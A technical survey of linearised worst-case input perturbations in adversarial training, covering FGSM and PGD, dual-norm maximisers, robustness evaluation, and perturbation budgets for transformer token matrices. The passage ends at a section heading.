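# Linearised worst-case input perturbations in the adversarial training of deep transformers

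## What is a worst-case input perturbation, and why linearise it?

Adversarial training fits a neural network so that small, deliberate changes to its inputs do less harm. The need for it became clear around 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too slight for a person to notice could make an image classifier mislabel a picture it had classified correctly. They called such inputs adversarial examples. Attacks on learned classifiers were already known, but it was surprising how little an input had to change to fool a deep network. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) traces the earlier attacks back to 2004, when researchers got past linear spam filters by editing the text of e-mails.

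The perturbation, δ, is the change added to the input, and the budget, ε, is the largest size it may have. Its size is measured by a norm, a rule for assigning a size to a list of numbers. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single number, and the L2 norm is the Euclidean length. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual L∞ budget is 8/255, so each colour value of each pixel may change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. An adversarial example is an input x + δ, with δ inside the budget, that the network gets wrong although it got x right. The worst-case perturbation is the δ inside the budget that raises the loss most. The loss is the number that training reduces, and it is large when the network gives the correct answer a low probability.

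Ordinary training picks the network's weights θ to make the average loss small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put a maximum inside that average:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here y is the correct label. The inner maximisation, in brackets, searches for the worst perturbation of one example, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce the loss at that perturbation. The formula is attractive because a small loss at the worst allowed perturbation guarantees a small loss at all of them, so no attack within the budget can succeed. In practice one finds δ, holds it fixed, and takes an ordinary training step on x + δ. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth and the maximiser is exact. Neither condition holds in the networks that Mądry and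 colleagues trained, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily.

### Why nobody computes the maximum exactly

Many networks are built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. Each pattern of active and inactive units gives a different linear function, so the loss over the budget is made up of many pieces, with many local peaks, and the slope at one point does not show whether a higher peak lies elsewhere. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) proves, building on work by Katz and colleagues, that finding the worst perturbation in a box is NP-hard for ReLU networks. A method that solved this problem quickly in every case would also solve a large family of problems widely believed to have no fast solution. Even approximation is hard according to *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness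 for ReLU Networks* (2018), which reports that no efficient algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of roughly ln n of the smallest adversarial change unless P = NP, where n is the number of neurons and changes are measured by their summed absolute size.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows why finding the exact worst case is hard. It turns a logical formula of m clauses into a network with one hidden layer and four ReLU units per clause. The network's highest output over the unit box is (m − u)/3, where u is the smallest number of clauses that any true-or-false assignment leaves unsatisfied. An exact method for maximising the output could therefore decide whether the formula is satisfiable. Adding small random noise to the weights does not remove this hardness.

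These results concern networks chosen to be difficult, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are difficult too. But adversarial training needs a perturbation for every example at every step, so even an exact method that usually finished within minutes would be too slow.

### Projected gradient descent and its cost

The standard substitute is projected gradient descent, or PGD. For an L∞ budget it runs as follows.

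1. Start from a random perturbation δ inside the budget.
2. Run the network forward on x + δ and compute the loss.
3. Run the calculation backwards to get the input gradient g, the derivative of the loss with respect to each input value (not each weight).
4. Add α·sign(g) to δ, where α is a small step size, so that every coordinate moves by α in the direction that raises the loss.
5. Project: set any coordinate of δ that has gone beyond ±ε back to ±ε. Then return to step 2.

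PGD-k repeats steps 2 to 5 k times. It is called "descent" because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. They also restarted the search from 100,000 random points around single examples. The end points were far apart but had similar losses, which suggests that other gradient methods would seldom find a much higher loss. They concede that an isolated higher peak could still exist.

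Each PGD step needs one forward and one backward pass, and the weight update needs another pair, so k steps require k + 1 pairs per batch. The steps must run one after the other because each starts where the last one ended. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) therefore estimate in *Adversarial Training for Free!* that PGD training takes roughly k + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, they measured 5,418 minutes with PGD-7 and 780 without it, a factor of 6.9 compared with the estimated 8.

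The rule overstates the compute a little because a backward pass to the input can skip the gradients of the weights. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) counts about four arithmetic operations per parameter per token for a forward pass plus an input-gradient pass; by the same convention, an ordinary training pass takes about six. The multiplier is then 1 + 2k/3, or 5.7 for seven steps. More elaborate losses raise it again. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), ten PGD steps with the TRADES loss, which also compares the network's outputs on clean and perturbed inputs, take as much compute as 27 forward passes, compared with 3 for an ordinary iteration. The search accounts for about 20 of the 27.

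### The linear shortcut

Close to x, calculus offers a much cheaper description of the loss, its first-order Taylor approximation:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ

The right-hand side is the linearised loss. The product g·δ multiplies each coordinate of the perturbation by the matching coordinate of the gradient and adds up the results. The perturbation that maximises this product within the budget has a closed form, so finding it takes no search. For the L∞ norm, it is δ = ε·sign(g). This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single full-size step and needs one forward and one backward pass. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained the same 18-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM and with PGD. FGSM training took 1,996 seconds and PGD training took 6,954.

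Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced FGSM in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly, whereas earlier explanations had blamed the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. If a unit computes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average magnitude m, then moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by εmn. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, so at a budget of 8/255 the shift is about 96m, even though no single input moves noticeably. Random signs would mostly cancel and give a shift nearer 2m. Designers favour nearly linear units because they are easy to train, and on this view the same property makes networks vulnerable to a linear attack.

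On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, FGSM raised the error rate of a maxout network (whose units each output the largest of several linear functions) to 89.4% when each pixel could change by up to a quarter of its range. Goodfellow and colleagues then trained the same kind of network on the average of its clean loss and its loss at the FGSM input, and its error on such attacks fell to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size instead left the error at 86.2%, so the benefit came from the direction of the perturbation and not from its size.

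*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its FGSM counterpart generally lie in different linear regions of a network, and that the FGSM direction crosses more boundaries between regions than a random direction does. This refutes the strict form of the linear theory, in which both images lie on a single flat piece. The linear approximation may still be good, because the loss can rise almost steadily across many boundaries if the slopes on either side are similar.

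Mądry and colleagues went back to multi-step search because, at large budgets, networks trained on FGSM examples overfitted to those examples and had no robustness to PGD. At small budgets, they found the loss was often linear enough for FGSM to produce a perturbation close to PGD's. Much of the later argument over one-step training is about where a given network and budget fall between these two cases.

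### What counts as the input of a transformer

Most of these experiments used convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. A transformer instead splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words for text and square patches for an image. It represents each token by an embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. For text, the model looks up the embedding in a table; for an image, it multiplies the patch's pixel values by a learned matrix. The model also supplies each token's position, then passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. The vectors between blocks are called hidden states.

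A block has two main parts. In the attention part, each token's vector yields a query, a key and a value. The model compares a token's query with the keys of the tokens it may attend to, turns the matches into positive weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the corresponding values; this is how information passes from token to token. The feed-forward layer then applies one small network to every token separately. Most current designs put a normalisation step before each part, which rescales a token's vector to a standard size. A residual connection adds the output of each part to what went in, instead of replacing it. With h for the hidden states:

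h′ = h + Attention(Norm(h))

h″ = h′ + FeedForward(Norm(h′))

An input perturbation can be applied at several places in the model. For images, it is normally applied to the pixels, where a budget such as 8/255 has a plain meaning. Text tokens are discrete, so no word lies at distance 0.03 from "cat", and there is no gradient with respect to the choice of word. The embedding is the first place where a gradient exists and can be perturbed instead. However, the result is usually not the embedding of any word, so resistance to such perturbations is not the same as resistance to rewording.

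One can also treat the hidden state at some depth as the input to the remaining layers. The Taylor formula applies unchanged, with g now the gradient with respect to that hidden state. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* does this with a "latent attack layer", and the backward pass of each search step can stop there. However, Goodfellow and colleagues found that when hidden states were perturbed, networks with unbounded hidden units made their activations so large that a perturbation of fixed size hardly mattered. A hidden-state budget therefore means little unless the typical size of the hidden states is also given.

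### Measuring robustness, and how a weak attack flatters

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and perturbation budget. Any real attack may miss a perturbation that would cause an error, so the measured figure is an upper bound on accuracy under the worst-case attack. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 87.3% on clean images and, with the same weights and the same budget for each attack, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20.

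*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack to make such figures comparable. AutoAttack combines two versions of PGD that set their own step size, a method that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, and a random search that uses no gradients. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Across 49 published models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one, and the gap exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them.

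Gaps of that size usually point to gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist but the network's gradients are not useful for finding them. This can happen unintentionally. For example, multiplying a network's final scores by a large constant changes no decisions, but it pushes the probability of the predicted class so close to one that the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero, and PGD then has no gradient to follow. One model that Croce and Hein tested classified 79.7% of inputs correctly under PGD with that loss, but only 40.2% under AutoAttack.

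Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that seven of nine recent defences relied on obfuscated gradients, and broke six of them completely and one partially. PGD training was one of the two that did not. The paper also lists warning signs of obfuscated gradients, such as a one-step attack that beats a multi-step one, or random sampling that succeeds where gradient-based attacks fail.

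Training on a linearised attack can lower the loss by making the attack ineffective instead of removing the vulnerability. This failure is abrupt in catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) reports accuracy under PGD-3 rising to 86% while PGD-10 broke the same network. Milder cases can reverse the ranking of two methods. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, a one-step method called SSAT beats plain PGD training under PGD-10 (52.4% to 48.4%) but loses to it under AutoAttack (38.3% to 44.3%).

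### Direction, size and training

There are three separate ways to judge whether the linear approximation is good enough. We can check whether the maximiser of the linearised loss lies near the true worst perturbation, compare the predicted rise in loss (g·δ) with the actual rise, or test whether training on the resulting perturbations produces a robust network.

Logistic regression passes one weighted sum through a fixed increasing curve, so FGSM finds the exact worst-case perturbation, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out. But even in this simplest of models the loss curves upwards, so the linearised loss underestimates the true loss. In deep networks, linearisation can also get the direction of the change wrong. Mądry and colleagues found adversarial perturbations for which g·δ was negative, so the linear formula predicted a fall in the loss.

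FGSM training uses the linear approximation only to choose δ and then computes the true loss at x + δ, so predicting the loss poorly may not do any harm. But each weight update changes the function being approximated, so an approximation that is accurate early in training may become inaccurate later.

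## Which perturbation maximises the linearised loss?

The linearised loss at x + δ is L(x) + g·δ. Its first term does not depend on δ, so the linearised maximiser is whichever δ inside the budget has the largest inner product with the input gradient g. Doubling the budget doubles that inner product and leaves the direction of the maximiser alone, so we can solve the problem for a budget of one and multiply the result by ε. The largest inner product for a budget of one is the dual norm of g:

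‖g‖\* = max over ‖v‖ ≤ 1 of g·v

The linearised loss can therefore rise by at most ε‖g‖\*, and some perturbation within the budget attains this bound. We still need to work out the dual norm and that perturbation for the budgets people use.

### Budgets in an Lp norm

Most published budgets use an Lp norm, which raises the absolute value of each entry to the power p, adds up the results and takes the p-th root. L1 is therefore the sum of the absolute values, and L∞ is the limit as p grows. The dual of the Lp norm is the Lq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. So L2 is its own dual, while L1 and L∞ are dual to each other. Hölder's inequality supplies the upper bound:

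g·δ ≤ ‖g‖\_q · ‖δ‖\_p ≤ ε‖g‖\_q

The proof uses Young's inequality, which states that ab ≤ aᵖ/p + b^q/q for non-negative a and b and for p strictly between 1 and ∞, with equality only when aᵖ = b^q. We apply it to each coordinate i with a = |δ\_i|/‖δ‖\_p and b = |g\_i|/‖g‖\_q, then sum over i. The terms aᵖ sum to one, as do the terms b^q, so the right-hand side is 1/p + 1/q = 1. Multiplying by the two norms gives Σ|g\_i||δ\_i| ≤ ‖g‖\_q‖δ‖\_p, and g·δ is at most the sum on the left. For p = ∞ the bound is immediate, because no |δ\_i| exceeds ε. For p = 1 it follows from replacing every |g\_i| with the largest one.

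The condition for equality also yields the maximiser. Each δ\_i must have the same sign as g\_i, and (|δ\_i|/ε)ᵖ must equal (|g\_i|/‖g‖\_q)^q. Taking the p-th root, with q/p = q − 1, gives

δ\_i = ε · sign(g\_i) · (|g\_i| / ‖g‖\_q)^(q−1)

Multiplying by g\_i and summing over i confirms that the gain is exactly ε‖g‖\_q. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, derived the same formula with Lagrange multipliers and noted that FGSM is the p = ∞ case. They also substituted the maximiser back into the loss, which replaces the inner maximisation with a gradient penalty, ε‖g‖\_q. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding*, apply the formula to iterative attacks. A step of size η raises the linearised loss at the current point by η times the dual norm of the gradient there, so each PGD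 step solves the same problem from a new starting point.

The exponent q − 1 determines how evenly the perturbation is spread over the coordinates. At p = ∞ the exponent is 0, so every coordinate with a non-zero gradient moves by the full ε, however small that gradient is. At p = 2 the exponent is 1, and the perturbation is εg/‖g‖₂, which is proportional to the gradient. As p falls towards 1, the exponent grows without limit, and in the limit only the coordinate with the largest gradient magnitude moves.

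For p strictly between 1 and ∞, a non-zero gradient has exactly one maximiser. For p = 1 or p = ∞, there can be many. Under an L∞ budget, a coordinate with zero gradient doesn't affect the linearised loss, so its perturbation can take any value between −ε and ε. Lyu and colleagues define sign(0) as 0, which leaves the coordinate unchanged. Under an L1 budget, coordinates that tie for the largest gradient can share ε in any proportion. Lyu and colleagues' formula for this case gives each tied coordinate the whole of ε, which exceeds the budget. *Tensorion* (2026), a paper on optimisers, states the general rule that, for any norm, the maximisers over the unit ball are the subgradients of the dual norm at g. A subgradient at a point is the slope of a flat surface that touches the function there and never rises above it. A function has one subgradient where it is smooth and many where it has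 a kink. The L1 norm has kinks where an entry is zero, and the L∞ norm has them where the largest entries tie.

Take g = (3, −4, 0) and ε = 0.1.

| Budget | Dual norm of g | Maximiser | Rise in the linearised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 3 + 4 = 7 | (0.1, −0.1, 0) | 0.7 |
| L4 | 5.91 | (0.080, −0.088, 0) | 0.59 |
| L2 | √(9 + 16) = 5 | (0.06, −0.08, 0) | 0.5 |
| L1 | 4 | (0, −0.1, 0) | 0.4 |

In the L∞ row the third entry could be anything from −0.1 to 0.1 without changing the gain.

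At equal ε, the L∞ budget allows the largest gain in the linearised loss because the L∞ ball contains the L2 ball, which contains the L1 ball. The usual budgets therefore differ widely in size. For CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 1, *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) pairs the standard budgets of 8/255 for L∞ and 0.5 for L2 with a budget of 12 for L1. If all 3,072 entries of the gradient had the same magnitude m, these budgets would allow gains of about 96m, 28m and 12m respectively. If only one entry were nonzero, with magnitude m, the order would reverse, with gains of about 0.03m, 0.5m and 12m. This last gain is impossible in practice because no pixel value can change by more than 1.

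The dual norm can also be used to estimate how small a perturbation can be and still change the predicted class. Let the margin be the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018), in *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms*, show that the linearised margin can reach zero only if ε is at least the margin divided by the dual norm of its gradient. With a margin of 0.35 and a margin gradient of (3, −4, 0), the smallest sufficient values of ε are 0.05 in L∞, 0.07 in L2 and 0.0875 in L1. Balda and colleagues propose averaging this ratio over a test set to measure robustness. The measure takes little computation, but its reliability depends on how accurate the linearisation is.

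### When a few coordinates hold most of the gradient

The L2 maximiser points along g and the L∞ maximiser points along sign(g). If no entry of g is zero, sign(g) has length √d in d dimensions, and the cosine of the angle between the two perturbations is

cos θ = g·sign(g) / (‖g‖₂ √d) = ‖g‖₁ / (‖g‖₂ √d)

The cosine is 1 when all entries have the same magnitude and falls towards 1/√d as one entry comes to dominate. If an entry is zero, the cosine also depends on whether the attack moves that coordinate. For g = (3, −4, 0), the cosine is 0.81 if the attack moves the third coordinate by ε in either direction. If the attack leaves it unchanged, √2 replaces √3 in the formula and the cosine is 0.99.

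Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, interpret (‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂)² as the effective number of coordinates in the gradient. It is 1.96 in the example because two entries of similar size account for the whole gradient. For a CIFAR-10 image whose gradient sits almost entirely in one coordinate, the cosine between the L2 and L∞ maximisers is 0.018, which puts them 89 degrees apart. If the gradient entries follow a bell curve centred on zero, the cosine is about 0.80 and the angle 37 degrees. Mehouachi and Jabari also prove that the angle between the L2 and Lp maximisers grows with p, so norms between L2 and L∞ give intermediate directions.

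Under an L∞ budget, the sign step maximises the linearised loss exactly, even when its cosine with the gradient is small. Only the largest change counts towards the budget, so moving an unimportant coordinate as far as the others uses no more of it. But when the gradient is concentrated in a few coordinates, most of the movement adds almost nothing to the predicted loss and still takes the input further from its starting point. At 8/255 the sign step on a CIFAR-10 image has a Euclidean length of 1.74, more than three times the usual L2 budget, and the linear formula has to hold over that whole distance. The sign step can also change abruptly. When a coordinate of the gradient goes from just above zero to just below it, the same coordinate of the step jumps by 2ε, whereas for any finite p above 1 the maximiser changes continuously as long as g is not zero. Mehouachi and Jabari link the combination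 of concentrated gradients and an L∞ budget to catastrophic overfitting, and adjust p during training to avoid it.

### Keeping pixels in range

Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so a perturbation must satisfy both this limit and the budget. Under an L∞ budget, each coordinate has its own limits, so the best choice is to move each pixel in the direction of its gradient's sign until the change reaches ε or the pixel reaches the end of its range. Clipping the FGSM step to the pixel range gives exactly this solution.

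For other norms, clipping leaves part of the budget unused. Suppose again that g = (3, −4, 0) and ε = 0.1, and that the second pixel value is 0.04, so it can fall by only 0.04. The L1 maximiser would lower that value by 0.1. Clipping reduces the change to 0.04, which gives a gain of 0.16 and leaves 0.06 of the budget unused. Croce and Hein prove that the best L1 perturbation comes from a greedy procedure, which takes the coordinates in decreasing order of gradient magnitude and moves each as far as its range allows until the budget is used up. Here, the procedure moves the first pixel value by the remaining 0.06, for a total gain of 0.34. Under an L2 budget, clipping also gives a gain of 0.34, but the true optimum moves the first value by 0.092 and gains 0.435.

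The box therefore makes L1 perturbations much less sparse than the formula for the ball suggests. Croce and Hein calculate that the greedy solution for a random image changes more than 2ε values on average, or over 24 when ε = 12. They found a related fault in earlier L1 versions of PGD, which projected onto the L1 ball and then clipped. The result is never further from the original image than the exact projection onto the allowed set, and is often nearer, so those attacks could not reach part of that set. The exact projection takes essentially the same time, and it strengthened almost every attack they tried. None of this applies to perturbations of embeddings or hidden states, which have no such box.

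### Budgets for a matrix of tokens

A transformer's input is a matrix with one row per token, so the input gradient G and the perturbation Δ are matrices of the same shape. Their inner product is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the reasoning about dual norms still applies. The choice of norm also determines how the perturbation budget is divided among the tokens.

The simplest constraint limits the Frobenius norm of the whole perturbation, the Euclidean length of all its entries taken together, to ε. The maximiser is εG/‖G‖\_F, which raises the linearised loss by ε‖G‖\_F. Each token moves in proportion to the length of its own gradient, so one influential token can receive nearly all of the perturbation. Each token's share also depends on the length of the text. If 512 tokens have equally long gradients, each moves by only ε/22.6.

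A separate budget per token limits the Euclidean length of every row of Δ to ε. The corresponding mixed norm is the largest row length of Δ, and its dual is the sum of the row lengths of G. The maximiser moves every token by the full ε along its own gradient, and the gain grows with the number of tokens. If each token has an L∞ limit instead, the constraint is the same as an L∞ limit on the whole of Δ, and the maximiser is ordinary FGSM. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) uses this L∞ budget, allowing every coordinate of every token's embedding to move by up to a fixed amount. The budget's stated purpose is to cover synonyms and paraphrases, but relating its size to actual edits takes a separate calibration.

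*Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* (He, Sutter and Gonon, 2025) uses an intermediate scheme, in which a set of simulated price paths shares one budget that bounds the p-th power mean of the paths' changes. To first order, the best attack changes each path by an amount proportional to the dual norm of its gradient raised to the power q − 1. With p = 2, the change is proportional to the gradient norm, as it is under a Frobenius budget. As p tends to infinity, the exponent falls to zero and every path gets the full budget. The same algebra would apply to tokens. At the other extreme, an attacker may change only one token. Balda and colleagues solve this case for any division of the input into groups, with an L∞ limit inside the chosen group. The solution is to take the sign step in the group with the largest sum of absolute gradients.

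A spectral-norm budget of ε limits the largest singular value of Δ, which is the most that Δ can stretch any unit vector. If all n tokens move in the same direction, each may move by only ε/√n, but tokens that move at right angles to one another may each move by the full ε. The maximiser is Δ = εUVᵀ, where G = UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of G, with singular values σ\_i and unit singular vectors u\_i and v\_i. *When Muon Meets Task Interference* (2026) sets out the standard proof for Muon, an optimiser that applies the same formula to updates of weight matrices. The inner product of G and Δ equals Σσ\_i u\_iᵀΔv\_i, and no term u\_iᵀΔv\_i can exceed ε because u\_i and v\_i have length one. The gain is therefore at most εΣσ\_i, and Δ = εUVᵀ attains this bound. The sum of the singular values is the nuclear norm, so the nuclear norm is the dual of the spectral norm.

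If G has fewer non-zero singular values than it has rows and columns, the maximiser is not unique. *Move on Muon* (2026) gives the full set of maximisers as the matrices ε(UVᵀ + W), where W has spectral norm at most one and acts only on directions orthogonal to those in U and V. Similarly, under an L∞ budget, the perturbation can take any value between −ε and ε wherever the gradient entry is zero.

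One can also put the budget on the nuclear norm. The dual norm is then the largest singular value, and the maximiser is εu₁v₁ᵀ, where u₁ and v₁ are the leading singular vectors of the gradient. *Trace-Norm Adversarial Examples* (2020) and *Generating Structured Adversarial Attacks Using Frank-Wolfe Method* (2021) apply this budget to images, treating the pixels as a matrix. The budget is convenient because each step needs only these two vectors, not the whole decomposition. The resulting perturbations add a blurring effect to the image.

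For a comparison, take two tokens with two-dimensional embeddings. The first has gradient (5, 12), of length 13, and the second has gradient (0, 4), of length 4. The singular values of this matrix are 13.52 and 1.48. With ε = 0.1:

| Budget on | Change to first token | Change to second token | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear norm | (0.034, 0.090) | (0.010, 0.026) | 1.35 |
| Frobenius norm (total) | (0.037, 0.088) | (0, 0.029) | 1.36 |
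| Spectral norm | (0.060, 0.080) | (−0.080, 0.060) | 1.50 |
| L2 norm of each token | (0.038, 0.092) | (0, 0.100) | 1.70 |
| L∞ norm (every entry) | (0.100, 0.100) | (0, 0.100) | 2.10 |

At equal ε, the gains always come in this order because each ball contains the ones above it in the table. The spectral perturbation moves the second token by −0.08 along a coordinate where that token's gradient is zero. This does not directly increase the linearised loss, but it keeps the two tokens' changes orthogonal, so both tokens can move by the full 0.1.

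The total-budget perturbation overtakes the per-token and spectral perturbations when all three have the same Frobenius norm. The per-token and spectral perturbations both have a norm of 0.141. Scaled down to 0.1, they increase the linearised loss by 1.20 and 1.06 respectively, less than the 1.36 from the total-budget perturbation, which by definition gives the largest increase at that norm. An ε of 0.1 is therefore hard to interpret for a transformer without knowing which norm it bounds and, for a total budget, how many tokens share it.

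### Linearising the logits and keeping the loss

So far the linear approximation has replaced the loss itself. One can stop a step earlier and linearise only the logits, the scores that a network assigns to the classes before it turns them into probabilities. The cross-entropy loss is log Σ\_k exp(z\_k − z\_y), where z\_k is the logit of class k and y is the correct class. Bertsimas, Boix and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Upper Bounds for Adversarial Training*, linearise each difference z\_k − z\_y separately. By the dual-norm argument its largest value within the budget is approximately

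z\_k − z\_y + ε‖∇(z\_k − z\_y)‖\_q

They put these values back into the exact loss and train on the result.

A two-class example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the correct class's logit leads by 4, which gives a clean loss of 0.018, and the budget allows a perturbation that reduces the lead by 6. The linearised loss adds 6 times the slope at the clean input, also 0.018, to the clean loss, giving 0.126. The exact loss at the new lead of −2 is 2.13. Both calculations use the same perturbation and the logits are perfectly linear, so the error comes entirely from the curvature of the loss. This error is largest for confident predictions.

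With more than two classes, the direction can also be wrong. Pang and colleagues show that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is a sum of the gradients of the logit differences, weighted by the predicted probabilities of the wrong classes. If two wrong classes are equally likely and their gradients are equal and opposite, the sum is zero. The linearised loss then gives no direction, although a step either way would raise the true loss. Treating each class separately avoids this problem but overestimates the possible increase in loss, because it assumes that both wrong classes can gain at once, which no single perturbation can achieve here.

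That second error is why Bertsimas and colleagues call their quantity an approximate upper bound. Giving each class its own worst perturbation raises the estimate, and they hope this outweighs the error from linearising the logits. They compared the estimate with the loss under PGD for networks trained on 46 small tabular data sets. With L∞ budgets from 0.0008 to 0.01, the estimate was larger than the PGD loss in 99% of checks, but this fell to 86% at a budget of 0.3 and 79% at 1.0. With L1 budgets it stayed at 98% or above. PGD may miss the true maximum, so these percentages may somewhat overstate how often the bound holds.

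Bertsimas and colleagues linearise the logits because a ReLU network's logits, unlike its loss, are exactly linear in a small enough neighbourhood of the input. This argument is weaker for a transformer, whose attention weights and normalisation steps are curved functions of the input. The method also needs a separate gradient for every wrong class, which means nine backward passes for CIFAR-10 and tens of thousands for a language model with that many tokens in its vocabulary.

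### Maximising the change in the whole output

Another option is to ignore the label and look for the perturbation that changes the network's output most. Let f(x) be the vector of outputs and J its Jacobian at x, so that f(x + δ) − f(x) ≈ Jδ. Under the constraint ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε, the Euclidean length of Jδ is largest when δ = ±εv₁, where v₁ is the top right singular vector of J. Either sign moves the linearised output by a distance of εσ₁, where σ₁ is the largest singular value of J.

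Balda and colleagues needed this version for regression, where a network predicts numbers and the loss is the squared error. If the true answer is unknown and one uses the network's own output as the target, the gradient of the loss is zero. The linearised loss then cannot be used to choose a perturbation, but the length of Jδ still has a maximum.

A perturbation in the worst direction can change the output far more than a typical one of the same length. *A framework for auditing grounding claims* (2025) reports a linear readout of a 64-dimensional hidden state with a largest singular value of 1.68. A perturbation of length 0.5 can therefore move the readout's output by up to 0.84, while 256 random perturbations of that length moved it by 0.095 on average.

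With an L1 budget the problem is easy, because the best δ puts the whole budget on the coordinate whose column in J is longest. With an L∞ budget and Euclidean output length, the problem is NP-hard even though the linearised network is just a matrix. The best δ is at a corner of a box, and a box in d dimensions has 2ᵈ corners. Balda and colleagues use a greedy rule that fixes the signs of δ one at a time, choosing each to make the sum of the signed columns so far as long as possible, but they give no guarantee that it finds the best corner.

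Storing J is often out of the question. For an autoencoder working on 680 × 480 colour images, Balda and colleagues put it at about 8 × 10¹¹ numbers. Power iteration finds v₁ without ever writing J down:

1. Start from a random vector v of length one.
2. Compute Jv, which takes one forward pass of derivatives through the network, and rescale the result to length one. Call it u.
3. Compute Jᵀu, which takes one backward pass, and rescale it to length one. This is the new v. Return to step 2.

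Each round multiplies the unwanted component along v₂ by (σ₂/σ₁)² relative to the component along v₁. For a Jacobian with rows (5, 12) and (0, 4), starting from v = (1, 0), one round gives v = (0.385, 0.923). The Jacobian stretches this vector by a factor of 13.51, and the maximum for any vector is 13.52. Convergence is this fast only because σ₂ is much smaller than σ₁. When the two are close, it can take many rounds.

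By the chain rule, the input gradient is g = Jᵀr, where r is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits. The L2 linearised maximiser is therefore the output of step 3 with r in place of u, and it equals ±εv₁ only if r lies along the dominant left singular vector of J. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, argue that one-step adversarial training protects poorly against iterative attacks because a single round does not get close enough to the dominant singular vector.

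That explanation is only partly convincing. The singular vector v₁ maximises the change in the output, but a large change need not be harmful. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so if v₁ produces such a shift, the loss does not change. The right vector for the linearised classification loss is therefore g. The singular vector is the better guide only if one measures harm by how far the logits move.

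### Adversarial training as a penalty on the Jacobian

Roth and colleagues measure harm this way in their main theorem. They define the (p, q) operator norm of J as the largest Lq length of Jv over all v with Lp length one. When p = q = 2, this norm is σ₁. The theorem equates two training procedures. One searches for a perturbation by projected gradient steps and adds the loss at that perturbation, with some weight, to the clean loss. The other adds a multiple of the operator norm of J to the clean loss, computing the norm at each training example by a generalised power iteration.

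The attack and the power iteration are equivalent under three conditions. The budget ball must lie inside a single linear region of a ReLU network, so that f(x + δ) − f(x) equals Jδ exactly. The attack must maximise the Lq norm of the change in the logits instead of the classification loss, with p and q each equal to 1, 2 or ∞. Its step size must tend to infinity, so that the perturbation after each projection depends only on the newest direction. The largest attack loss in the ball is then ε times the operator norm of J, and each step of the attack matches the corresponding step of the power iteration. The theorem also covers the combinations of p and q for which the operator norm is NP-hard to compute. In those cases the two procedures still take the same steps, but neither is guaranteed to find the maximum.

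Practical attacks violate all three conditions, so the argument depends heavily on experiments. Roth and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and found that perturbations from iterative attacks on the cross-entropy loss aligned strongly with the leading singular vectors of the Jacobian, taken at the last hidden layer. Adversarial training shrank the singular values. A direct penalty on σ₁, tuned to give the same clean accuracy, made networks as robust as adversarial training did and took about as much computation. They also tried an older penalty on the spectral norm of each layer's weight matrix, which bounds σ₁ for all inputs and takes less computation, but it barely improved robustness. They measured robustness with projected gradient attacks, using ten steps by default, which is weaker evidence than AutoAttack would give.

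For a transformer, the first condition fails at every budget because attention and normalisation leave no region in which the network is exactly linear. For small budgets, where the network is smooth, the largest change in the logits is ε times the operator norm of the Jacobian J, plus an error that shrinks like ε². At practical budgets, the size of this error depends on how quickly the Jacobian changes around the input.

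## How does a small perturbation pass through a transformer?

The Jacobian of a whole transformer is too large to write down, but the chain rule splits it into one factor per layer, and each factor has a simple form. We can multiply δ by these factors in layer order to get the first-order change in the output. Backpropagating the gradient of the loss through the same factors gives the input gradient g, which is enough to compute the linearised maximiser.

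### One residual step after another

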